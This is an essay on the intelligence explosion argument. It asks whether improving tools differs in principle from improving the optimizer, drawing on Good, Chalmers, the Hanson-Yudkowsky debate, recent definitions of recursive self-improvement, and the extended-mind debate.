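# Whether improving tools differs in principle from improving the optimizer

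## The explosion argument and the two levels it separates

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. People have argued for its possibility since about 1960. One argument is that humans have greatly improved their knowledge and tools while keeping roughly the brains they had when they took up farming, whereas an AI could improve the thing that does the improving. Critics answer that this contrast depends on what counts as part of that thing. A historian with a notebook, a laptop and a library can work out far more than the same historian without them. If such tools count as parts of the thinker, humans have been upgrading the thinker for thousands of years, and a self-improving AI would not be new in kind.

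### Good's argument

The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined a machine so capable that people could set it to designing a better machine. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The version that everybody quotes is a few lines in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It comes apart into four steps:

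1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first step is a definition and the second is hard to dispute, so most of the doubt concerns the fourth, which Good left largely implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposes that each generation of AI creates a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, and concludes by mathematical induction that some system will be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The induction needs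 what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He points out that this could fail. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it started, however many generations followed.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single measurable thing. It does require some capacity, such as programming ability, where a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with more of it.

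Good and Chalmers compare designers and ask whether each can produce a better one. Neither version of the argument has a premise that distinguishes brains from tools. The premise that separates human history from the future of AI came from a different source.

### Optimizers and their protected level

In June 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", part of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson that was later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The essay describes an optimizer as a process that reliably finds rare, highly ranked outcomes in a large space of possibilities. If a car's parts were shuffled at random, the result would almost certainly not move anybody anywhere. A working car is therefore an extremely improbable arrangement of its atoms, and an optimizer regularly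 produces such improbable things. Human engineers and natural selection are both optimizers, though natural selection favours whatever replicates efficiently. Neither has perfectly consistent preferences, so Yudkowsky offers the description as an approximation of what they do.

He then separates the object level, which is what an optimizer works on, from the meta level, which is the structure of the optimizer itself and determines how it searches. Before humans, the object level of life on Earth included cats, butterflies and dinosaurs. The meta level was the cycle of natural selection, in which genes mutate and recombine, organisms reproduce, and some leave more descendants than others. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than that cycle. Yudkowsky finds this unsurprising because the cycle started by accident, while the cat is the product of billions of years of selection.

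A cat's brain also searches for solutions, but what the cat learns is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams without having worked out how, and no beaver could work out how to build a beehive. Human brains were the first to produce both a huge range of artifacts and a growing stock of them, because language and writing carry skills from one generation to the next. Human brains also design much faster than selection does. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design.

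Yudkowsky sees the same arrangement in both of the major optimizers Earth has had. Each new adaptation opens the way to others, and each scientific discovery makes further discoveries easier, so products accumulate at an accelerating rate. The process that does the searching stays almost the same. He calls this process a "protected" level because its results don't change it, just as programs don't rewrite the interpreter that runs them. He compares the arrangement to someone jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs never get stronger.

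For the human case, Yudkowsky points out that people today have the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers, and that inventing Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, did not make its inventor think in accordance with it. He also argues that no training in rationality can turn a person picked at random into Albert Einstein, and concludes from this that a few genetic quirks outweigh every self-help book of the twentieth century. This is a fair comment on advice, but it is less convincing about everything else humans have built around their brains. An average physics student with a computer can solve problems that nobody alive in 1700 could solve, and the student's brain is presumably no better than theirs.

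Yudkowsky grants exceptions. Sexual reproduction changed how selection itself works by adding mating and recombination to the older cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Writing and science changed how humans search for knowledge. He thinks these rare changes were so powerful that each began a new epoch in which everything went faster, though he also thinks science changes the brain only shallowly.

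Some of the examples Yudkowsky chose to illustrate the line between the two levels are hard to classify without making a further decision about where the line lies. When he went through the history of life again in November 2008, he noted that the first cells left the cycle of mutation and selection nearly unchanged but opened an enormous region of new designs for selection to explore. He called whether cells belong to the meta level "a matter of taste", adding that anyone who counts sex should count cells as well. DNA also opens new designs, but it alters selection directly by copying information more faithfully, and he wondered whether any sufficiently drastic change to the search should count as meta. He remarked cheerfully that his abstractions were already breaking down.

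On this account, an AI able to redesign itself down to its machine code could try to improve every part of itself that does the optimizing. The machine code at first, and later the laws of physics, would stay fixed, but they do none of the searching. Humans are different because the brain does most of their optimizing, and its design stays fixed however much they learn. Yudkowsky adds that full access to its own code would not by itself guarantee that an AI improves, since a weak AI with that access would be like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

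He uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. In a wider sense, the term covers any improvement that raises a system's ability to improve itself further. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses it more broadly still, for AI systems that build entirely new ones and even for cases in which humans still do almost all of the work. An argument that holds for an AI with no protected level does not necessarily apply to a laboratory whose staff use AI to write code.

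### Two ways to draw the graph

The human economy began to grow much faster with farming and faster again with industry. Hanson had used that record to guess at the pace of growth after the next big innovation, perhaps a world economy that doubles every month. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong data to extrapolate from.

Hanson's kind of graph plots products against time. It works as long as the optimizer runs at a constant rate, because a century then represents a fixed amount of searching. The curve may well bend upward as discoveries lead to more discoveries, but one can still extend it with some confidence. Once the optimizer changes, a century no longer represents a fixed amount of searching. Yudkowsky wanted to graph optimization power in against optimized product out. In a self-improving AI, the product includes the optimizer, so the output feeds back into the input, which he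 describes as folding the graph in on itself. Even if the relation between input and output stays the same, the curve over time will look quite unlike Earth's history.

He had no quarrel with extrapolation where the optimizer barely changes. Suppose the next big invention were a series of drugs, each good for five IQ points. He could believe that the economy would then double every seven years or so. What he could not accept was a forecast that gave the same doubling time whether the invention was a pill or a superintelligence. (Hanson answered that he was averaging over possible inventions, and did not claim that all of them would have the same effect.)

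If a savings bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total received after three years is $30, and the sum *y* grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the result is exponential, *y* = e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, uses these two equations to show the difference that recursion makes. He argues that a recursive process should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a sudden and enormous rise in capability, and that a smooth path between the two would require an unlikely coincidence.

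The equations do not support a conclusion that strong. A reader pointed out under the essay that *m* can take any value, and that no particular value separates slow growth from fast. Money reinvested at 1% a year also feeds back on itself, and it takes about 70 years to double. Yudkowsky did say that nobody could really describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these, and that such analogies are good for qualitative predictions at best. The bond example does show that feedback can change the shape of a curve, so a trend from before the feedback is a poor guide to what happens after it.

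The historical argument also has a weak spot, because the number of human brains has grown even if each brain runs at a constant rate. When Hanson raised the example of farming, Yudkowsky estimated that it had supported a hundred times as many people in some areas, and conceded that in this sense it may have reached the meta level. If so, human history was already a partly folded graph long before AI.

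Yudkowsky (2013) draws the contrast more neatly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He writes that the gains from agriculture, science and computers all compounded, but humans could never use them to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. An AI could make the equivalent of all three improvements. This version of the argument identifies improvements that were unavailable to humans, but leaves open how large the returns on them would be.

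### The boundary objection

Suppose a programmer writes a better compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Everything she writes now runs faster, including the tools she will use to write the next compiler. Whether she has improved a tool or improved herself depends on where we draw the system boundary, the line between what counts as the improving system and what counts as its surroundings. If the system is the programmer alone, she has improved a tool, since her brain is unchanged. If the system includes her computer, it has altered part of its own machinery for producing programs, which is self-improvement. One can redraw the boundary around an AI just as easily, and treat most of its code as equipment that a small core uses. One can also draw it around all of civilization, in which case writing, universities and computers were all self-improvements.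 Hanson told Yudkowsky early on that his story depended on what counts as object and what as meta, and later asked why all such changes should not count as recursive. The AI researcher François Chollet later based a case against an intelligence explosion on civilization's long record of improving itself.

Yudkowsky was tired of hearing people insist that humanity is already going through an explosion, and he complained about it in a December 2008 post in his debate with Hanson. He thought it was "pragmatically worth drawing" a distinction between inventing agriculture, which feeds more inventors, and directly rewriting one's own source code. Anyone who wants to argue that the two would turn out alike must first accept that they are different.

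That seems right, but it is a modest claim, and someone who defends the distinction could mean something stronger. "Principled" might mean at least three things here.

One possibility is that facts about the system determine where the line between optimizer and tool falls, whatever anyone's purpose in drawing it. A watershed is like this, because the terrain determines which sea the rain drains into, and a farmer and a geologist with good maps will mark the same ridge. If that were true of the line between optimizer and tool, anyone who knew exactly how the programmer and her computer worked would know which description of her afternoon was correct.

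A weaker possibility is that the line depends on a purpose, and that facts settle where it falls once someone has chosen the purpose. The accounting distinction between fixed and variable costs works this way. Rent is a fixed cost for someone planning the next month and a variable cost for someone planning the next twenty years. The distinction is still real, because once the period is chosen, the terms of the lease determine which kind of cost the rent is. Similarly, someone forecasting the programmer's output over a year might have good reason to include the computer, while someone who wants to know what she can do in an examination hall might have good reason to leave it out.

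Or the line between improving tools and improving the optimizer might be arbitrary, like the border of a constellation. Astronomers need an agreed border, but a slightly different one would have worked as well.

Yudkowsky's remarks point to the purpose-relative reading. In the same December post he sorts the causes behind a finished bridge into five levels: natural selection, which built the engineer's brain; the brain's circuitry; methods such as science; knowledge, for example of gravity; and the job of building the bridge. He calls the boundaries between them "semi-arbitrary" and says one has to draw them somewhere.

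One of his examples, though, looks like a case that plain facts could decide. Suppose somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job unless the AI uses X for its own memory. If it does, it can install the new algorithm in itself, and the level at which it solves problems merges with the level that designs its mind. Whether the AI runs on X is a fact about the AI and doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But the example works only for someone who already counts the memory store as part of the AI. Someone who regards the store as a tool, like a filing cabinet, will say that the AI has improved its tools. The same choice arises when a scholar invents a new card index, which could be counted as part of the scholar's mind or as a tool.

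### Whether the explosion argument needs the line

Whether improving tools differs in principle from improving the optimizer is a separate question from whether there will be an intelligence explosion, even though believers in an explosion might be expected to defend the distinction and sceptics to reject it.

Neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's depends on a distinction between improving tools and improving the optimizer. Among the routes to greater-than-human intelligence, Chalmers lists a brain embedded in an ever more sophisticated environment, so that the two form an "extended mind". Such a mind might find further ways to extend itself, and an explosion could begin there, although he suspects that the biological core would soon hold it back. A person can therefore count every laptop as part of its owner's mind and still expect an explosion. Scepticism does not depend on the distinction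 either. The philosopher David Thorstad, a firm sceptic, grants in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that AI may come close to human general intelligence. He attacks the growth assumptions, arguing among other things that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on, which would affect both a self-rewriting AI and a team of humans with good tools.

A change on the self-improving side is also not enough for an explosion. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, which speeds up the programs it translates, run on its own source code. This is self-modification on any reading. He supposes that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which leaves it time to find a few more savings on the next pass. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and stops at 25%, because each improvement causes only a fifth as much improvement in the following round. Yudkowsky writes *k*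 for this ratio, the loop gain. When *k* is below 1, the gains die out. He also concedes that progress can accelerate exponentially without any change to the meta level, if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get.

Yudkowsky uses the distinction more narrowly, as a reason to set the historical record aside. If humans have only ever improved their products, then ten thousand years of economic growth are weak evidence about a system that improves its own optimizer, and nobody can rule out an explosion by pointing to the past. But if tools and institutions are part of the optimizer, the past is a record of self-improvement, and in recent decades the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, at a few per cent a year. Thorstad calculates that, at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

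## What could make a change count as improving the optimizer

In November 2008, two weeks into his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson raised an objection that is still hard to answer. Yudkowsky had just explained that a computer mouse was not recursive enough to set off an explosion. Hanson replied that many important innovations widen the range of things people can change. Selective breeding, for example, let people improve wheat on purpose instead of taking it more or less as they found it. Each such innovation creates new openings for growth, although Hanson noted that growth rates themselves had very rarely changed. He asked, "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" and why the word should be reserved for changes to mental architecture.

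The following week Hanson argued more generally that one can describe almost any new thing as unprecedented or as another instance of something familiar, depending on which features one picks out, so the issue was which features to use. Yudkowsky answered that it is a weak response to choose a description too coarse to show the new feedback loop and then extend the old trends. Both points are fair, so an answer to Hanson needs a test that an AI rewriting its own search algorithm passes and a wheat breeder fails. Ideally the test would also work for someone who has not yet decided what belongs to the mind and what is equipment, because otherwise Hanson can draw the line somewhere else.

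### The awkward cases

Borderline cases are useful for choosing between tests of what counts as improving the optimizer, because almost all tests agree on the clear cases. Examples include sexual reproduction, which is Yudkowsky's archetypal example of a rare change to the optimizer, and Bayes's theorem, which by his account barely changed how its inventor reasoned. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, contrasts an AI that buys more memory with one that engineers a faster kind. Another example is a laboratory that gets more done by hiring more researchers, though none of them becomes more intelligent.

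In the last case, one AI wants a second AI to do some job, so it improves the second's code. The second wants something from the first and improves the first's code in return. Neither can alter itself, but both keep getting better. Similarly, if a function *f* only calls *g*, and *g* only calls *f*, neither function calls itself, but running either one starts an endless loop.

### Changes inside the mind

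The most obvious reply to Hanson, that a change improves the optimizer when it happens inside the mind that does the optimizing, is far too broad. It would include learning a phone number, which changes the brain, and inventing Bayes's theorem, since the inventor had the theorem in his head. Yudkowsky means only changes to the algorithms that do the thinking, not to what they have learned. For AI, he admits that the line between the two is blurred in theory, but he thinks one can often draw it in practice.

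Language models blur the line between a program and its data. Most of what a model can do depends on its weights, billions of learned numbers that the program running the model treats as data. An AI could change how it thinks by retraining its weights, without changing any code, while rewriting only the program might just make it faster. Rewriting its own code also doesn't guarantee any improvement. Yampolskiy mentions computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection but still do exactly what they did before.

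The word "self" is also unclear, because if an AI replaces most of its code in every generation, it is not obvious what has stayed the same. Yampolskiy suggests speaking of "recursive source-code improvement" instead, and thinking of the AI as building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning only that the improvement process refers back to itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can happen through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, and no single program has to rewrite itself.

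The two AIs qualify on these looser readings but not on a strict one, because each AI changes only the other. Excluding them for that reason would be strange, since merging them into one program with two modules would make the same edits self-modification without changing how they work.

Yampolskiy is stricter about people. Although he classifies a team of scientists and AI as a possible case of indirect recursive improvement, he says that today's computer scientists building better AI with better software tools does not really count as self-improvement, because the scientists remain unenhanced. This reasoning holds only if the tools are not part of the thing that improves, and Hanson disputes that.

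### Changes near the root

Yudkowsky also offered a way to grade changes instead of dividing them into two kinds. He arranged his five levels of causes behind a finished bridge as a tree. The metacognitive level, the process that built the mind, is at the root. The levels below it are, in order, the cognitive level (the brain's algorithms), metaknowledge (discoveries about how to discover), knowledge, and the object level.

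He argued that changes nearer the root have greater impacts because their effects cascade down through everything below. Suppose a programmer writes a chess-playing program. She uses her knowledge of chess, her knowledge of how to solve programming problems, and neural circuitry that natural selection designed and she cannot inspect. An AI given the same job would also use knowledge, metaknowledge and cognitive algorithms, but its programmers built its mind, so their object level is the AI's metacognitive level.

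Sexual reproduction changed the process at the root of the tree. Bayes's theorem belongs to metaknowledge, above the theory of gravity and below the brain. Placing it there seems better than answering yes or no to whether it improved the optimizer. The tree leaves out hiring researchers and buying memory because it sorts kinds of search, not amounts, so a laboratory that doubles its staff still has the same five levels.

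With the two AIs, the causes no longer form a tree. Each AI's object level is the other's metacognitive level, so tracing the causes upward leads in a circle. Something similar happens in a single AI that redesigns its own mind, where the top and bottom levels merge, and Yudkowsky thinks this merger is what is new about such an AI. But a circle alone doesn't separate AI from toolmaking. Hanson had opened the debate with circles of this kind, in which tools of type A help people improve tools of type B, B helps with C, and C helps with A. A circle could be a sign of recursion that sets AI apart only if it has to pass through the cognitive level, and applying that test requires knowing which things belong to that level.

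Yudkowsky uses two comparisons to support treating the cognitive level as special. When early AI researchers typed large amounts of human knowledge into programs that lacked good algorithms for using it, almost nothing happened. Chimpanzees, whose brain circuitry differs from ours, would not get far if somebody told them to test their ideas by experiment. These comparisons are good evidence that knowledge is useless without the right algorithms, but weaker evidence that the next large gains will come from better algorithms. A human brain that grew up without language or teaching would not get far in physics either.

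### Changes to the procedure

Several papers on AI agents use a test that says nothing about depth. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, writes one round of improvement as

*A′* = *I*(*A*, *D*, *B*)

Here *A* is the agent before the round, *A′* is the agent after it, *D* is a record of the agent's experience, and *B* is a limited resource budget. *I* is the improvement operator, which is whatever turns *A* into *A′*. The process is recursive when accepted changes alter *I* or its effective search space, so that later rounds produce a different distribution of candidate changes. An agent that repeatedly criticizes its own work with a fixed prompt does not meet this condition.

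This test doesn't depend on whether the changed part lies inside the mind. Yang ranks the things an agent might change, from its current answer up through its memory, skills, prompts and weights. He puts "meta-improvement" at the top, meaning a change to the parts that analyse failures, propose changes or search for better versions. Editing a short script outside the model might therefore pass the test even when replacing all of the AI's weights might not. But if the model itself proposes the changes, new weights alter *I* as well, so applying the definition requires knowing what proposes the changes.

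Other papers draw a similar line. *Gödel Agent* (2024) contrasts an agent whose behaviour improves under a fixed learning algorithm with one that also updates the algorithm. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds an intermediate group of agents that modify themselves but not yet the process that generates later modifications. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds the requirement that a new procedure must govern later attempts at improvement. Bayes's theorem doesn't meet this requirement if its inventor writes it down and goes on reasoning as before, but it does if a statistician builds it into the software that picks her next experiment. Whether the theorem improves the optimizer therefore depends on how someone uses it.

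In Yang's notation, more memory of the same kind, or more researchers who use the same methods, increases *B* without changing *I*. Hiring someone who looks for improvements that nobody else in the laboratory would have considered does change *I*. So does a new memory design, if it changes how the search for further improvements runs. Yampolskiy also excludes buying more memory and counts designing faster memory, because he thinks adding resources alone does not make a system better at improving itself. But he then says that hardware mostly adds speed and that meta-improvements need new algorithms, which would exclude the faster memory too.

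The two AIs meet the criterion when considered together. The second AI will improve the first in the next round, so any edit to the second alters the *I* of one of them.

The phrase about the search space broadens the criterion more than it seems to. Hanson complained that many innovations change the range of things people can change, which fairly describes enlarging a search space. If enlarging the search space is enough, the wheat breeder qualifies, along with most of human history. Without the phrase, only changes to *I* itself count. Sex would then still qualify, but cells would not, because they mainly opened up new designs.

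### Changes that free a protected part

Another possible test, based on Yudkowsky's idea of a protected level, is whether a change makes it possible to modify a part of the optimizer that could not be modified before.

Sexual reproduction is a weaker example than one might expect because, on Yudkowsky's account, it altered the cycle of selection once but gave selection no ability to go on redesigning that cycle, which remained protected. A change to how evolution works also has to benefit the organisms that carry it within a generation or two, or it dies out, so biologists cannot explain the origin of sex by pointing out that it speeds up evolution. The inventor of Bayes's theorem did not change his own protected level even once, since he had neither the knowledge nor the power to rewrite his brain. An AI would free part of its protected level by learning to design new kinds of memory for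 itself, but not by buying more of the kind it already has.

Things other than minds also have parts that can be freed in this way. Hanson described innovation as opening up an inheritance that nobody could usefully develop on purpose before, and wheat genes fit that description well. Yudkowsky could correctly answer that wheat genes do none of the breeder's optimizing, but that answer depends on knowing which parts do the optimizing.

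Even a system that rewrites everything about how it improves can also be described as a fixed program with changing data. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that a changing improvement procedure can be stored as code that a single fixed interpreter reads and runs. The interpreter adds work. Sunehag proves a polynomial limit on this extra work, but it can still change which of two procedures does better.

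Yudkowsky would reply that a fixed part does not matter if it does none of the searching. That seems right for machine code, but he also calls the human brain and natural selection protected "interpreters", and both do a great deal of searching. The useful question is how much of the search the fixed part determines, which is a matter of degree.

### Better at getting better

A change could also count as improving the optimizer if it helps the system make later improvements, whichever part of the system it alters. Yampolskiy requires a recursively self-improving system to get "better at getting better". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007, which required self-improvement to expand a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

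Sunehag makes this precise with two conditions. First, the old system must have helped produce its successor, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the successor came about. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag measures each improvement from the system that made it, because a successor measured against a fixed target could look better at improving just because it started closer to that target. He calls the process recursive improvement when such gains continue over several generations.

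One of Sunehag's examples is a program that searches an unordered catalogue for particular strings of ones and zeros. As it searches, it divides the entries into groups and saves them, so a later search can start from one of those groups. For several rounds, each search takes less work than the one before because it uses the groups made in the previous round. The program can follow the same rule throughout. The process counts as recursive by Sunehag's criterion, but not by one that requires the procedure to change.

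If we measure work in steps, a faster chip doesn't count as an improvement, because it only runs the same steps in less time. More memory can count, if it lets the system keep results it would otherwise have to recompute. Yampolskiy concluded the reverse. Hiring can speed up progress without counting as an improvement, because thirty people working in parallel may finish sooner than ten while using more labour in total. Sunehag makes a similar point about societies, where progress can accelerate even as each comparable advance takes more work.

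Yudkowsky expected sex to make selection replace old adaptations faster and to raise the limit on how much genetic information a species can maintain against mutation. Those changes would improve the optimizer, but they aren't evidence that the next improvement to selection became any easier, so an optimizer can improve without improving recursively. Hanson's question about the word "recursive" applies to both kinds of improvement.

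### The farming exchange

Farming is where Yudkowsky gave the most ground. In June 2008 Hanson, checking Yudkowsky's account against the record of economic growth, had named farming as one of the great accelerations. Yudkowsky admitted that farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations, and remarked that this showed how the optimization viewpoint differed from the economic one. He then worked out how farming would look from his side:

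1. Evolution gives people language, a general grasp of cause and effect, and long-range planning.
2. People notice that sowing seeds makes plants grow, realize that this could help in six months' time, and tell their friends and children. So far, this has no direct significance for optimization.
3. In some areas, a hundred times as many badly fed farmers take the place of well-fed hunter-gatherers. Many more people are now optimizing, each perhaps slightly worse than before.
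4. Farmers become good enough to produce a surplus, tax collectors steal it, and governments, cities and specialized professions follow.
5. People in the cities invent writing.

At the third step, Yudkowsky conceded that because more resources can sometimes produce more optimization, the trick of farming "may have hit back to the meta level in that sense". Hanson was not satisfied and asked why we should worry that a future change to the optimizer would cause a speed-up if such changes had not caused the past ones.

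In November Yudkowsky drew more careful distinctions, proposing that an optimizer's speed depends on slope, resources and efficiency. Slope is the number and quality of the improvements within reach. Resources are things like computing power or population size. Efficiency is how much searching a given quantity of resources produces, which depends on how the optimizer works. Farming increased resources by multiplying brains. But Yudkowsky had introduced the meta level as the structure of the optimizer, and adding brains of the same kind doesn't change that structure. If adding brains counts as improving the optimizer, then so do hiring researchers and buying memory.

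Extra resources may also speed up an optimizer less than expected. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that the speed of natural selection rises with the logarithm of population size, up to some maximum. By that rule, growing a population from ten thousand to a million would make selection only 50% faster. He warned that other optimizers need not follow this rule, and there is no particular reason to think that human inventors do.

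Yudkowsky thought the surplus from farming mattered even more than the population growth, because it could support specialized professions. Specialization is harder to classify than population growth. It changes how a society searches for solutions without changing anyone's brain, and it is more than an increase in headcount. It counts as a gain in efficiency if the optimizer is the society, but as an improvement in surroundings if each brain is a separate optimizer. Yudkowsky therefore has to decide what the optimizer includes before he can classify the effect of farming he rated highest.

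Hanson had called Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism". Yudkowsky rejected the label in November and denied believing that an innovation's impact is proportional to how meta it is. He pointed out that brains became far more sophisticated between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, although very little that was meta happened in that time. An object-level innovation can have a huge impact if it opens the way to many others. Hanson agreed that impact depends on much more than whether an innovation is meta, and suggested that the amount of new search space an innovation opens is also a useful guide.

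Four days later Yudkowsky drew his five-level tree and wrote that changes nearer the root have greater impacts. The two statements are compatible if the tree describes a tendency, other things being equal. Hanson had granted roughly that in June. Classifying a change as an improvement to the optimizer is therefore not enough to predict how large its effects will be.

### Which tests need a boundary

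| Change | Inside the mind? | How near the root? | Alters the procedure? | Frees a protected part? | Makes the next improvement easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual reproduction | Inside selection, which has no mind | Top level | Yes | No, changes it once | No evidence that it does |
| Bayes's theorem, for its inventor | In his head, not in his circuitry | Third level | No | No | No |
| Buying memory | Yes, if memory is part of the mind | No level fits | No, adds to the budget | No | If it saves repeated work |
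| Designing better memory | Yes, if memory is part of the mind | Second level, for a new memory algorithm | If the search for improvements changes | Yes | Not through speed alone |
| Hiring researchers | Only if the laboratory is the mind | No level fits | If they search differently | No | Not by numbers alone |
| Two AIs improving each other | Only if the pair is the mind | The levels form a circle | Yes, for the pair | Yes, for the pair | If each edit helps with the next |

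Whether a change is inside the mind depends entirely on where we draw the mind's boundary. Whether it frees a protected part depends almost entirely on that boundary too, since the part has to be one that does the optimizing. The causal tree depends on it somewhat less, because natural selection built brains, and not the reverse, whatever we call the mind. But someone placing a notebook in the tree still has to decide whether it belongs with the brain's algorithms or with the knowledge they use.

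The other two tests also need a boundary, but this is less of a problem for them. Sunehag treats the boundary as a choice that one must keep fixed throughout a comparison. Many language models run inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, checks the answers and decides whether to try again. A prompt from the controller counts as outside help if the boundary includes only the model, but as the system's own work if it includes both. Either choice will do. Once it is fixed, one can run the next round of improvement with and without the change to see whether the change reduces the work needed, and can also check whether the procedure now proposes different things.

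The procedure test comes closest to answering Hanson. It distinguishes an AI that rewrites its own search algorithm from a breeder who produces better wheat by her usual method, because only the AI has changed the procedure it uses to make improvements. But a breeder who invents a better breeding method and then uses it has also changed her procedure, so she passes too. To exclude her, Yudkowsky would have to add that the procedure must be part of a mind, but her method is partly in her head and partly in her seed trays and record books.

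## Whether tools can be parts of a mind

The wheat breeder keeps part of her method in her record books. Most people would say the books are not part of her mind, but some philosophers defend extended cognition, the view that some things outside the brain are literally parts of a person's thinking. If they are right, the breeder may be improving her mind when she improves her books.

### Otto and Inga

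The best-known case for this view is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Andy Clark is a philosopher of cognitive science. David Chalmers also spelled out Good's argument, so he has argued both for extended minds and for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. According to a footnote, the two listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the thesis.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turning or press a button to turn it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about a second in the head but only 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time needed to choose the button. They also found evidence that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a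 player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. That difference can't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about whether it matters.

This reasoning relies on the parity principle, the general rule that something outside the head is part of thinking when it does a job we would readily call part of thinking if it happened inside the head. Clark's 2008 version, which the philosopher Wheeler quotes, adds the words "for that time", so a tool can be part of someone's thinking for a few seconds and then stop being part of it.

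The more famous example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. They also imagine a twin whose body and brain match Otto's exactly but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to the wrong street, and on their view his belief is different from Otto's.

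Clark and Chalmers don't think every notebook counts as part of a mind. Otto's meets three conditions: he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically. A possible fourth condition is that he consciously accepted each fact at some point and wrote it down for that reason. They are less sure about this one, since people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook, or can't read it in the shower. They reply that Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep and may not be able to when she is drunk.

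One worry is that if tools can be parts of a mind, the whole internet could be too. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail several of their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Anyone with a phone can now meet the conditions of constant use and easy access, so automatic trust is the main condition left to exclude the internet. Oddly, this means that someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells them has a more extended mind than someone who checks its answers.

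Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalized AI. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, he says that outside information counts when it is properly integrated with what the biological core knows. New Scientist reports his practical concern that people who extend their minds with generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services fail. Biological memories like Inga's can fail too, but a power cut doesn't make them all fail at once.

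### Belonging to a mind and being used by one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa say they think this line of argument rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. They sum it up in a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Things can interact closely without one being part of the other. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but is not part of the muscle. In the same way, Otto can depend on his notebook all day without its being part of his memory.

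Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on what goes on inside it, and they propose two marks of a cognitive process. The first is that it involves symbols whose meaning does not come from convention. The word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but nobody agreed on what a particular pattern of firing neurons should mean. The entries in Otto's notebook are in English, so their meaning is conventional. The second mark is that the process works in the distinctive ways psychologists have found in brains. Notebooks, radios and DVD players all store or process information, but they do it differently from brains and from one another, so Adams and Aizawa doubt that a useful science could cover brains and tools together. They base this on present evidence and accept that it could turn out to be wrong.

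Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), opens with its own joke, that a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral pattern because it was coupled to the monkey. No single neuron thinks, but neurons are parts of things that do. Likewise, coupling is supposed to make a notebook part of a larger system that thinks, not a thinker itself. Clark also imagines Martians who can store pictures of pages they have seen and read them later in their heads. He argues that we would surely call this memory, even though the stored words get their meaning from convention.

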